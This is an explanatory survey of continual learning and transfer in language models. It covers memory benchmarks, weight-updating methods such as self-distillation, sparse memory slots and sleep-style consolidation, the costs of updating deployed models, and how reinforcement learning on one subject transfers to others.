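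Halfway through, after question 20, the database changes. The electronics table gets a new column with updated prices, but the old column stays, so a query that used to be correct still runs without an error and returns an outdated price. One table is renamed and loses some of its rows, and a new table takes over its role. A system has to detect that some of what it learned is no longer true. Asawa and colleagues found that systems often kept relying on mistaken early assumptions even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

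A high score on these tasks doesn't prove that a system learned anything, because a strong model may do well from the first problem. Asawa and colleagues therefore ran each system a second time without any history, so that it met every problem as if it were the first. The difference in reward between the two runs is the gain. To compare tasks, they divided it by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (average reward with history − average reward without) / (maximum reward − average reward without)

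For example, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, earned 22.05 of 40 possible points on the database task with its history and 8.20 without it. The gain was 13.85 points, or 43.6 per cent of the possible 31.80.

The simplest system kept its whole history in the context. Notepad let the model maintain its own notes. Mem0 automatically extracted facts at each step and retrieved the ten that seemed most relevant. ACE updated a playbook of lessons after every problem. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex compacted long conversations. The table below gives each system's normalised gain across the six tasks, first from the paper and then from the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* as it stood on 25 November 2026. Snorkel AI is a company that helped build the benchmark.

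| System | Model | Gain in paper (%) | Gain on leaderboard (%) | Cost of all six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | 24.1 | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 | 24.1 | $39 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 | 22.4 | $18 |
| Full context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 18.9 | $18 |
| Full context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5 | 19.5 | $50 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 | 18.2 | $32 |
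| Full context | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4 | 15.5 | $8 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6 | 12.0 | $27 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4 | 8.1 | $13 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 | 7.7 | $63 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 | 15.6 | $14 |
| Full context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 | 3.6 | $15 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. With Sonnet 4.6, full context beat notes. But with GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained as much as full context for the same price, and it ranks ahead of it on the leaderboard. The margins of error for those two results were 5.9 and 9.1 percentage points, so neither has a clear lead. ACE supports their argument better, because it cost the most and gained little.

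Most of the leaderboard's figures are close to the paper's, but the gain for GPT-5.4 with Notepad has doubled, which is a reason not to rely much on the exact ranking. The leaderboard had no models newer than those in the paper, so it provides no evidence about Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

Having a history sometimes made performance worse. In the poker task, Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) over 120 hands when it played each hand without any history, but only 115 with Notepad. In the sales task, one system reacted to the latest result instead of using several years of evidence. It first concluded it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York and forecast flat sales of about 228 a year. When its score slipped from 0.945 to 0.936, it instead forecast growth of about 16 per cent a year, with sales reaching 580.

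Notes and full context also had different strengths. Asawa and colleagues measured the gain on the first problem after a change, when a system has only old knowledge to use, separately from the gain on later problems. Sonnet 4.6 with Notepad was best at carrying over old knowledge, while full context and Claude Code adapted faster to new conditions.

The best gain of 25.4 per cent may be better than it sounds, because no person or machine could earn the maximum on the database task except by luck. That would require answering every question correctly without a single exploratory query, even the first question about an unfamiliar database. Snorkel AI is still working on human baselines for some of the tasks, so nobody knows what a skilled analyst would score. The series are also short compared with a job that lasts months, and the comparison left out methods that change a model's weights.

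### Learning a board game

EBR-bench measures learning over a longer period. In *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI had models repeatedly play the opening part of Earthborne Rangers, a card-based game about exploring a wilderness. The game is obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorised good strategies, and it needs little spatial reasoning. One playthrough takes a person two to four hours, and players can complete up to 21 objectives.

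The models received the rules, a card database and a map. They could take notes, and they knew that only the last fifth of their playthroughs would count. At the launch in July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no visible improvement across 30 playthroughs. They stayed far below an experienced player, who had completed 20 objectives. Newer models scored somewhat higher than those of a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

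Their mistakes were fairly basic. In this game, damage takes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round and gets about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and got about 7.7 rounds a day, while random play got 5.3 rounds. They also tried few of the 32 basic types of deck, even though the best deck might score twice as much as the worst.

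Epoch AI also gave the models a strategy guide written by an experienced player, but with it they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. So poor notes were only part of the problem, and the models also struggled to use good ones. A later, more detailed guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

The first human comparison relied on one player's memory of the game. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a better comparison from July and August, with 15 recruits who had varying experience of games. They used a text interface much like the models' and had up to ten playthroughs, but only the last two counted. Two recruits dropped out early. The best human score so far is all 21 objectives.

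Epoch AI also hired an outside auditor, Generality Labs, which reviewed the original version of the benchmark in July. The auditors praised the game but thought the set-up might hide some of the models' ability to learn. The agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes. The auditors suggested making the models reorganise their notes regularly, warning them before each compaction and giving them more playthroughs. Epoch AI declined, arguing that coping with compaction and keeping good notes were part of what it wanted to measure. It had tried 18 playthroughs, but the extra ones made little difference and cost a lot.

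The software settings did affect scores. A single playthrough is long enough for a model to compact its context several times. Starting compaction at 250,000 tokens instead of near the end of the window kept the context shorter and made summaries more frequent. With this change, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or almost three objectives, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower.

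The auditors also wanted a test that would isolate the effect of notes and compaction. Epoch AI had just added a partial version, in which it gives a model only two playthroughs, tells it to score as high as possible immediately, and takes the better result. The learning score is the better of the two scored playthroughs in a longer run minus this result. In July, learning scores were either negative or indistinguishable from zero.

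GPT-6 Astra arrived in September and got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts, according to *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's profile page for a researcher who works on the benchmark. It did so by exploiting one powerful card, which let it avoid much of the game's fatigue and travel. The best human player in the study and earlier models had also used the card, but none of those models had made full use of it.

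Epoch AI considered the tactic legitimate but banned the card because it wanted to test broader learning than finding one trick. The ban did not significantly affect the performance of several other leading models. Astra's published score comes from a run without the card. Since its release, Epoch AI has seen frontier models score above the median person on average and occasionally match the best.

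A model could reach those scores by playing well from the start, so the learning scores are better evidence that the models learned from practice. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had completed 5 more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other frontier models had gained 2 or 3. That is a clear change from July, although the gain of 5 is the highest figure and comes from a single experimental setting. The method may slightly understate learning, because a model with two playthroughs can also learn from the first.

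It is harder to tell whether people learn more. For them, Epoch AI compared the best of the last two playthroughs with the best of the first two, because a person can play for the first time only once. The recruits knew their early attempts wouldn't count and may have taken more risks in them, which would make their improvement look larger than it was.

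## Can a deployed model keep learning in its weights?

Notes and long contexts leave the model unchanged. The alternative is to keep training it after release, and several new methods do this with much less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning. They cost more than keeping a text file, so it helps to know when they are needed. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), Harrington and colleagues examined which kinds of change a model must learn in its weights and which it can handle with better instructions or notes.

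They ran eight methods on one model, Qwen3-8B, which has eight billion weights. Two methods changed only text: GEPA rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best, and ACE maintains a playbook of lessons. Four trained all the weights: ordinary fine-tuning, a form of self-distillation (explained below), and GRPO and SDPO, which both learn from scores on the model's own answers. Cartridges compresses context into a small set of stored numbers, and In-Place Test-Time Training compresses it into temporary weight changes.

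In one test, the model learned three unrelated subjects in turn: using software tools, answering questions about company finances, and biology. GEPA improved quickly on finance, then lost almost all of the gain during the biology stage. Self-distillation was the only method that finished at or above its starting score in all three subjects. The test put GEPA at a disadvantage by requiring it to use a single prompt throughout. A system that could identify the current subject could have saved the finance prompt and reloaded it when needed.

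Another test used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, along with facts that stayed the same. GEPA learned the most new facts, but its score on the stable ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Self-distillation's score on the stable facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. However, many of the edits only changed the formatting. When Harrington and colleagues kept only changes of fact, self-distillation no longer lowered the score on stable facts, but it didn't learn the new ones either. GRPO and SDPO learned a little, scoring about 0.22 on the last set of changes, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model.

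The model also used companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020 to predict whether each share price would rise over the next 30 days. GEPA, ACE and GRPO became less accurate on future years, while self-distillation's accuracy rose to about 62 per cent. This is weak evidence because each year had only 50 test reports, so the standard error is about 7 percentage points when only one future year is left to test.

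In the last test, models did chains of tasks in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. ACE's playbook raised a larger model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from zero to 40 per cent, but the training data came from a stronger model's successful attempts, so the result doesn't show that a model can learn this way from its own experience.

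No method was best in every setting. Written lessons worked for procedures, and rewriting the instructions was the fastest way to add new facts, but skills in several subjects accumulated better in the weights. Harrington and colleagues conclude that changing the prompt is not enough in most of their settings. But they mainly tested one small model with its reasoning mode off, and a stronger model might make better use of its notes.

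### Training on the model's own answers

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model on answers that someone else supplied, while reinforcement learning trains it on answers it generates itself. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two on mathematics, chemistry, tool use and a simulated robot task. When both methods reached the same level of skill on the new task, reinforcement learning left the model's other abilities almost intact, while fine-tuning damaged them.

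Suppose that a question has two acceptable answers, A and B, and a wrong one, C, and that the model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Reinforcement learning rewards A and B equally. In the ideal case it scales both up in proportion, to 0.86 and 0.14. Fine-tuning on a textbook that always answers B pushes B to 1. Both models are now always right, but the second has changed more. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures by how much:

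KL = Σ new probability × ln(new probability / old probability)

It is 0.36 after reinforcement learning and 2.30 after fine-tuning. A model that always answers this question correctly cannot have a value below 0.36.

This distance, measured only on the new task, predicted how much a network forgot about other tasks. In a small network that learned to tell odd digits from even ones, it explained 93 per cent of the variation in how well the network still recognised clothes. Swapping the old and new models in the formula raised this to 96 per cent. In language models, the original distance explained 71 per cent. How far the weights had moved explained 58 per cent at most, even when Shenfeld and colleagues scaled each change by its importance, as elastic weight consolidation does.

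Shenfeld and colleagues then fine-tuned the small network on the correct answers closest to its original predictions, and it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning's advantage comes from keeping the model close to its old version, which training on the model's own answers tends to do. They don't know why a large shift on one task damages others, and they did not test the largest models.

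Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and often a developer has only examples of good work. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, get around this by using one model in two roles:

1. The student sees only the question and writes an answer.
2. The teacher, which is the same model with a worked example in its context, gives its own probabilities for each next word of the student's answer.
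3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's, and the cycle repeats.

The method depends on the teacher being better than the student. On a tool-use test, the model solved 42 per cent of the problems unaided and all of them when shown an example. Training makes some of that in-context improvement permanent.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether a model with seven billion weights could learn new knowledge from Wikipedia articles it had never seen, about natural disasters in 2025. Some of the test questions were indirect, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year.

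| Method | Fully correct answers (%) | Indirect questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0 |
| Further pretraining on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
| Right article placed in the context | 91 | 100 |

Self-distillation clearly beat fine-tuning and came close to the last method, which assumes a search that never fails. When the model learned three skills in a row, it also kept the earlier ones.

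The method takes about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning and four times as long. It also needs a model that is good at learning in context. It did worse than fine-tuning on a model with three billion weights, but better by four points on one with seven billion and by seven points on one with 14 billion. Models trained this way still forget some of what they learned, and the test covered a sequence of only three skills. Shenfeld and colleagues also haven't shown that the method works with ordinary user conversations, which contain few expert examples.

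Harrington and colleagues used a variant in which the teacher is the model from the end of the previous stage. This teacher pulls the student back towards the old answers, which may be why the student kept its skills well but failed to learn the changed facts.

### Updating a few memory slots

Another way to limit the damage is to change very few weights. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues replaced part of one layer in a small language model with a pool of a million memory slots (*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, 2025). Each slot has a key and a value, as in attention, but here both are trainable weights. For each token, the layer finds the 32 slots whose keys match best and combines their values.

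Some slots help with grammar or other general work, so changing them would cause forgetting. The algorithm therefore looks for slots that the new material uses heavily and ordinary text rarely uses. It gives each slot a score:

score = share of the new batch's lookups × ln((*B* + 1) / (*b* + 1))

*B* is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison, and *b* is the number of those that use the slot. With 1,000 comparison batches, a slot that gets 2 per cent of the new lookups scores zero if every batch uses it, while a slot that gets 0.5 per cent scores 0.023 if nine batches use it. When the model learned single facts, the algorithm changed only the 500 top-scoring slots at each step and froze everything else.

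The model learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another. Its score on a separate set of questions then fell by 11 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for LoRA and 89 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning, even though it had learned at least as many of the new facts as models trained by those two methods.

These tests covered facts, and a skill may not fit into a few slots as easily. The model also had memory layers from the start, which most models lack. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds these layers to pretrained models and also reports fast learning with little forgetting.

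### Adapters generated from a document

An adapter is the small set of weights that LoRA adds to a frozen model. Its correction to each weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices, so it needs few numbers. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million entries, while two thin matrices, one with eight columns and the other with eight rows, have about 65,500 in total.

Normally, a developer has to train each adapter. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network, a hypernetwork, to produce adapters directly. The language model reads a document, and the hypernetwork compresses the model's internal activity and converts it into the two thin matrices for each layer. With the adapter loaded, the model answers questions as if the document were in its context. The hypernetwork is trained beforehand, so turning a new document into an adapter takes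 a single pass. In a test of finding one hidden item, the method was almost perfect on texts more than four times as long as the model's context window.

*Internalizer* (2026) applies the idea to a much larger model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights. With an adapter generated from a document of up to 4,096 tokens, the model's top guess for the document's next token was right 84.9 per cent of the time, about 22 percentage points more often than without the adapter. Predicting the next token is easier than recalling the document, because the model is given the correct preceding text each time. If its errors were independent, it would reproduce a 20-token passage perfectly only about 4 per cent of the time. *Internalizer* presents the system as a basis for further training and does not show that it helps with real tasks.

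Generated adapters avoid catastrophic forgetting because the original weights never change. But a system that makes one for every document soon accumulates many and needs a way to select which to load, much as a retrieval system needs a way to select passages. *Latent Merger* (2026) combines the compressed forms of several documents into one adapter. In *vSFT* (2026), an agent turns a supervisor's spoken-style corrections into new adapters as it works, so its weights change after each round of feedback.

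### From Titans to sleep

Google researchers have tried to build continual learning into the network. *Titans* (2025) pairs attention over a short window with a small network for long-term memory, which keeps training while the model processes its input. At each token, this network predicts the value that goes with a key, and gradient descent adjusts its weights to reduce the error. The gradient is close to zero when the prediction is already accurate, so surprising tokens change the weights much more. *Titans* reports that the design works on contexts of more than two million tokens. *Titans Revisited* (2025) found the results hard to reproduce because Google had released no code and left several design choices unclear.

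Titans extends the context more than it replaces it. *ATLAS* (2025), a follow-up, notes that usually nothing the memory learned survives once it is cleared. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that temporarily changes a standard model's existing weights. Harrington and colleagues reset it after every input in their comparison, so it predictably learned almost nothing lasting.

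*Nested Learning* tries to fill the gap between fast and permanent memory. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) observe that a standard language model has only two speeds: attention adapts to every token, while the other layers stop changing after training. Their alternative is a chain of blocks that update at different intervals:

interval of a block = longest interval / the block's update frequency

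If the slowest block updates every 4,096 steps, a block with a frequency of 16 updates every 256 steps, and one with a frequency of 256 updates every 16 steps. Each block adds up its gradient steps between updates and then applies them together. Fast blocks pick up new information quickly but soon lose it. Slower blocks keep it longer, so the model can partly recover what a fast block has lost. The Hope model combines this chain with a version of Titans that also learns its own update rule.

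Behrouz and colleagues call Hope's results promising on tasks that include learning new languages and answering questions about new texts. Hope is a proof of concept, and its ability to modify itself can make it unstable. *VisionHOPE* (2026), which adapts the design to images, had to limit the size of the updates to keep the network stable.

In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that Hope only postpones forgetting. New knowledge still has to fit into the same number of weights, and it can overwrite old knowledge when all the blocks update at once. So they add a separate phase in which the model takes in little or no new input. Google Research presented the work to a wider audience in *The sleep framework* in October 2026, a year after the first version became public.

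Sleep has two stages. In the first, consolidation, the model unlocks unused weights in a slower block and leaves the block's existing weights unchanged. The model from before this expansion, with its recent memories, is the teacher, and the expanded model is the student that learns to match it. As in self-distillation, the student trains partly on its own outputs. It is also rewarded for continuing passages as the teacher did. Consolidation combines replay with added capacity, so the model needs a reserve of unused weights.

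The second stage, dreaming, uses reinforcement learning. The model generates its own practice material, mostly about what it has recently learned, and mixes parts of the network that do not normally work together to connect different subjects. Behrouz and colleagues report that sleep helped models learn facts, learn from a few examples, and perform long-context and continual-learning tasks. Because no person checks the dreams, a model could train on its own mistakes.

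### A hundred tasks in a row

A model that kept learning after deployment would need to withstand far more updates than the three in the self-distillation experiment. In *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a model 100 sets of 50 or 100 question-answer pairs in sequence, and did not let it keep old examples. One series used random pairs of symbols, another used invented facts, and the third used real questions that the model had been unable to answer.

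After ordinary fine-tuning on all 100 sets, the model answered an average of 1.2 per cent of the questions correctly. The best single remedy raised this to 8.1 per cent. The best combination reached 34.9 per cent with four remedies:

- replay of examples that the model generated itself
- a penalty for changing its predictions
- a penalty for changing important weights
- a new LoRA adapter for each set, which the algorithm then merged into the main weights

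Replay and merging helped most, and together they helped by more than the sum of their separate effects.

The methods can be combined, but even the best combination lost about two thirds of the material. The test reused the training questions, so the model only had to memorise the answers. A plain text file would have kept every question-answer pair. Comparing the two on skills that are hard to write down would be fairer to weights, but Zhang and colleagues did not test such skills.

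### The costs of changing weights after release

If a model learned from each user separately, users could no longer share one copy of its weights. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB, so separate copies for a million users would take up 140 million GB. Adapters a thousandth of that size would cut the total to 140,000 GB. But the most durable method in the 100-task experiment merges its adapters into the main weights, so each user would still need a full copy.

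Bad data is also harder to remove from weights than from notes. If an assistant has written down the wrong phone number, someone can delete the line. If the model has been trained on that number, the error has no single location in the weights, and later updates build on it. The developer can restore a copy saved before the mistake, but must then repeat all the good updates made since. In the Wikipedia test, many of the edits were not real changes of fact, and self-distillation damaged the model's knowledge of unrelated facts until Harrington and colleagues cleaned the data. If all users shared the updates, one person's errors or private information could reach everyone else.

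Another drawback is that the model in use no longer matches the one that passed the safety tests. The difference may not show up in average scores. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (Cho, Chunara and Behrouz, 2026) trained a four-billion-weight model on 256 medical questions. The model's average accuracy on four other tests rose by only 0.05 percentage points, but its answers changed from right to wrong on 3.56 per cent of the questions and from wrong to right on 3.61 per cent.

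Those tests covered science, common sense and arithmetic, but an update could alter a model's refusals of dangerous requests in the same way. Automated tests could run after every update, but human experts could not keep up if each user had a different model that changed every day. The KL divergence might help identify the riskiest updates, since measuring it requires no data from old tasks, but it predicted forgetting in language models too loosely to replace a test.

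These drawbacks help explain why most developers still do not update a model's weights after deployment. In October 2026, Google Research described language models as largely static once deployed. *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (Dorovatas, Schwerin et al., 2026) likewise observes that work on adapting agents typically assumes a frozen model. Neither source documents a large laboratory updating weights separately for each user of a product, but neither surveys products, and companies do not always disclose how theirs work.

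Dorovatas and colleagues propose using an outside memory for rapid learning and occasionally training the model on what that memory has stored. If all users received the same updates, developers could test each one like a new release. A client's preference for phone calls would then stay in the outside memory, and only lessons useful to many users would need to enter the weights.

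## When does learning one task help with another?

Updating weights that all users share is worthwhile only if what the model learned on one job transfers to others. Suppose a model has learned to summarise news articles. Transfer is positive if the model then learns to summarise contracts from 100 examples, where an untrained model would need 1,000. It is zero-shot if the model can summarise contracts without training on any. Transfer is negative if the model does worse on contracts than one that never saw the news. This may happen if it has learned to rely on the opening paragraphs, because news articles put the main points first and contracts often don't.

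### Reusable features

Transfer works because tasks can share features, the patterns that a network's units respond to. In an image network, the first layer usually detects edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into more complex patterns. Edges are as useful for recognising trucks as for recognising dogs. A developer can therefore copy the early layers of a trained network into a new one, add later layers with random weights, and train on the new task.

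In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues measured how well the features in each layer of a network transfer from one task to another. They divided ImageNet's 1,000 kinds of object into two random halves, with about 645,000 photographs each, and trained an eight-layer network on each half. Then they copied the first few layers of one network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers from scratch on the other half. Copying one or two layers had almost no effect on accuracy. Copying three lowered it slightly, and copying four or more lowered it further.

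Part of the loss occurred because the later layers had specialised in the objects they were trained on. In a control experiment, the copied layers came from a network trained on the same half, so the task hadn't changed, but accuracy still fell if the cut was in the middle of the network. Neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during training, and the new upper layers could not relearn the match while the lower ones were frozen. This mismatch explained most of the loss at layers three to five, and specialisation explained most of it at layers six and seven.

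When the copied layers kept training, the drop in performance disappeared, and the networks beat those trained only on the target half by 1.6 per cent on average. Control networks that trained for just as long on one half did not get the same benefit. Features transferred less well when one half contained only man-made objects and the other only natural ones.

### Measuring transfer as saved data

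Accuracy alone doesn't show how much work pretraining saves. Suppose that a pretrained model reaches a given score with 1 million examples of a new task, and a fresh model of the same size needs 5 million. Pretraining was then worth 4 million examples. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured this quantity for language models that moved from English text to the programming language Python. When Python data were scarce, it followed a simple formula:

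transferred data = *k* × *D*^α × *N*^β

*D* is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning, and *N* is the number of weights, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. The other three values are constants fitted to the experiments:

| Pretraining data | *k* | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half code in other languages | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

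For a model with 40 million weights fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, the formula estimates that pretraining on text is equivalent to about 140 million more characters of Python, or 475 times the fine-tuning data. Hernandez and colleagues read a value of roughly 1,000 times off their measured curves, so the formula's estimate is about half the measured value. If the pretraining data also includes other programming languages, the estimate rises to about 550 million characters.

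Both exponents are below 1, so the returns diminish. After pretraining on text, ten times as much Python multiplies the transferred data by only 1.5, while ten times as many weights multiplies it by 2.4. Hernandez and colleagues interpret a small α as a sign that the two kinds of data are close. The value of β was the same for both kinds of pretraining, which suggests that it depends on the network's design and the target task.

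They tested only one target language and measured only how well the models predicted the next token. A later formula, from *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024), separates what more pretraining can fix from what it can't:

loss = (*A* × *p*^(−*a*) + *G*) × *f*^(−*b*) + *E*

Here *p* is the amount of pretraining, *f* is the amount of fine-tuning data, and *E* is the loss that remains however much data there is. As *p* grows, the term containing it shrinks towards zero, but *G*, the transfer gap, stays the same. If the gap is large, a developer has to collect more examples of the task itself.

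Pretraining can also hurt when there is plenty of data for the new task. In the Python experiments, models with a million weights trained on more than 100 million characters of Python did better from scratch than after pretraining. With that much data, a new model can learn the useful features itself, so pretraining helps little, and the old weights can be a bad starting point. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, which resembles the loss of plasticity in networks that train on thousands of tasks. They did not try to fix it with better training settings, and they say that large models might behave differently. Yosinski's networks still benefited from copied layers with 645,000 target images, so plentiful data doesn't always make earlier training harmful.

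### Tasks that get in each other's way

Tasks can hurt each other by competing for capacity. The two-weight model used earlier to explain forgetting had to output 2 for the input (1, 1) in task A and 3 for (1, 0) in task B, and only the weights (3, −1) do both. A third task that requires an output of 5 for (0, 1) would need the second weight to be 5. No pair of weights can then solve all three tasks, and improving performance on one will eventually make performance on another worse. The heavily trained small model that got worse at English whenever it improved at Spanish had a similar problem.

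Tasks can also pull the weights in opposite directions even when one setting would suit both. Suppose the weights in the original two-task model are (2.5, 0), so the output is 2.5 for each task, which is too high for A and too low for B. With a learning rate of 1 and half the squared error as the loss, A's step is (−0.5, −0.5) and B's is (0.5, 0). The changes to the first weight cancel out, so one step of training on both tasks moves the weights to (2.5, −0.5). This solves A but leaves B's error unchanged.

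To detect a conflict, researchers multiply the two steps entry by entry and add the results. Here the sum is −0.25. A negative sum means that a small step for one task makes the other worse (*One Model for All Tasks*, 2025). Gradient surgery removes the part of each step that opposes the other. A's step becomes (0, −0.5) and B's becomes (0.25, −0.25), so the weights move to (2.75, −0.75). That solves A and brings B's output up to 2.75. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) applies the idea to language models that learn several subjects by RL. Conflicts were much more common in some parts of the model than in others, so the method corrects each part separately.

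According to *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026), tasks interfere less in RL than in fine-tuning on supplied answers. As with forgetting, supplied answers change the model more, and these changes overlap between tasks. In RL, the overlap between two tasks usually sums to nearly zero. That also means the tasks barely help each other, so the result explains why RL does little damage better than it explains any benefit to other subjects.

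### Reinforcement learning on mathematics

Developers often use mathematics and code for RL because a program can check the answers. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 reasoning models and found that most of those that did well at mathematics had not improved in other areas. Models trained by RL generally transferred better than models fine-tuned on worked solutions.

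They then trained Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, on mathematics alone, either with RL or by fine-tuning on long worked solutions. RL raised its average on four mathematics tests from 27.7 to 53.8 per cent. On four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions, its average was 45.7 per cent before training, and it rose to 53.2 with RL but fell to 21.1 with fine-tuning.

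The evidence for transfer to other kinds of reasoning is weaker than it looks. Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing a model's average relative gain outside mathematics by its gain in mathematics. On other reasoning tests, this index is about 80 per cent for the RL model, but it falls to about 15 per cent without ACPBench, a planning test on which the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4 per cent. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model scored 54.3 per cent on ACPBench before RL training, not 10.7. Much of the original gain may therefore reflect how the model had to present its answers.

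Cheng and colleagues provide a better test because they trained two families of models, Qwen and Google's Gemma, on the same problems. Some of their scores, in per cent, are below. "Tuned" means fine-tuned on worked solutions, and "RL" means reinforcement learning on mathematics.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen tuned | Qwen RL | Gemma before | Gemma tuned | Gemma RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 | 63.0 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 31.4 | 28.4 |
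| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 18.8 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 8.9 | 30.8 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 61.8 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 49.6 | 65.0 |
| Tool use | 30.9 | 4.1 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 9.3 | 52.6 |
| Science | 42.2 | 0.0 | 46.4 | 36.7 | 0.0 | 32.5 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 23.9 | 68.1 |

RL on mathematics made Qwen better at planning and worse at using tools, and did the opposite to Gemma, so the effect depends on the model as well as the subject. Fine-tuning did much more damage, though it also produced the largest gain in competition mathematics. Models that had learned to write out long reasoning may have scored zero in science because the test cut off answers at 4,096 tokens, so they probably hadn't forgotten all their science.

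Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's RL training improved its mathematics as well as its programming. Its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam rose from 33.1 to 46.2 per cent, but its score for following instructions slipped to 56.7.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the mixed results to a change in the strategies a model prefers. For each of 240 questions, they compared 16 answers Qwen gave before RL with 16 it gave afterwards. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13 per cent of the later answers used a strategy missing from the 16 earlier ones, although more samples from before RL might have included it. Performance on a programming problem improves if RL on mathematics favours a strategy the problem needs, and drops if RL made that strategy rarer.

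Giving the models many attempts also helps show whether RL taught them something new. On AIME 2024, RL roughly doubled Qwen's success rate on a single attempt, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 90 to 83 per cent. The drop is only two problems, but it suggests that RL mostly made the model more reliable at problems it could already solve. On BoxNet, a task that Qwen rarely solved before RL, the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34 to 51 per cent.

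### Between other subjects and environments

Transfer between subjects can be very lopsided. *When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used RL to train a model with four billion weights on 5,000 problems from one subject, then tested it on four. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
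| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on logic problems about people who always lie or always tell the truth improved performance in mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics problems did. Only training on logic problems substantially improved performance in logic.

Some of these gains probably come from learning to give answers in the right format rather than from better reasoning. The science test, GPQA, normally offers four options, so guessing would earn about 25 per cent, yet the model started at around 10 and was still below 20 after training on mathematics. A model that scores worse than chance is probably failing to give answers that the grading program can read, and almost any RL with a checked answer could teach it to give readable ones. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic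 Verifiers* (2026) found this problem in a mathematics test, where the untrained model scored 13 per cent largely because it ignored the required answer format. Fine-tuning on a different kind of mathematical task taught it the format and raised the score to 55 per cent, and RL added another 10 points.

Negative transfer can also depend on the training schedule. Yang and colleagues' model scored 38.3 per cent in science after training on science alone, but 25.4 if it then trained on mathematics. When it trained on mathematics first, it scored 40.8. Training on science before or after logic lowered the logic score, but mixing mathematics, science and logic raised that score from 88.1 to 95.4.

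*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculated the minimum accuracy that the models could be expected to reach, and found a different pattern. Training on mathematics helped other subjects the most, but mathematics was also the hardest subject to improve by training on something else. Results vary too much between models and data to support a general ranking of subjects yet.

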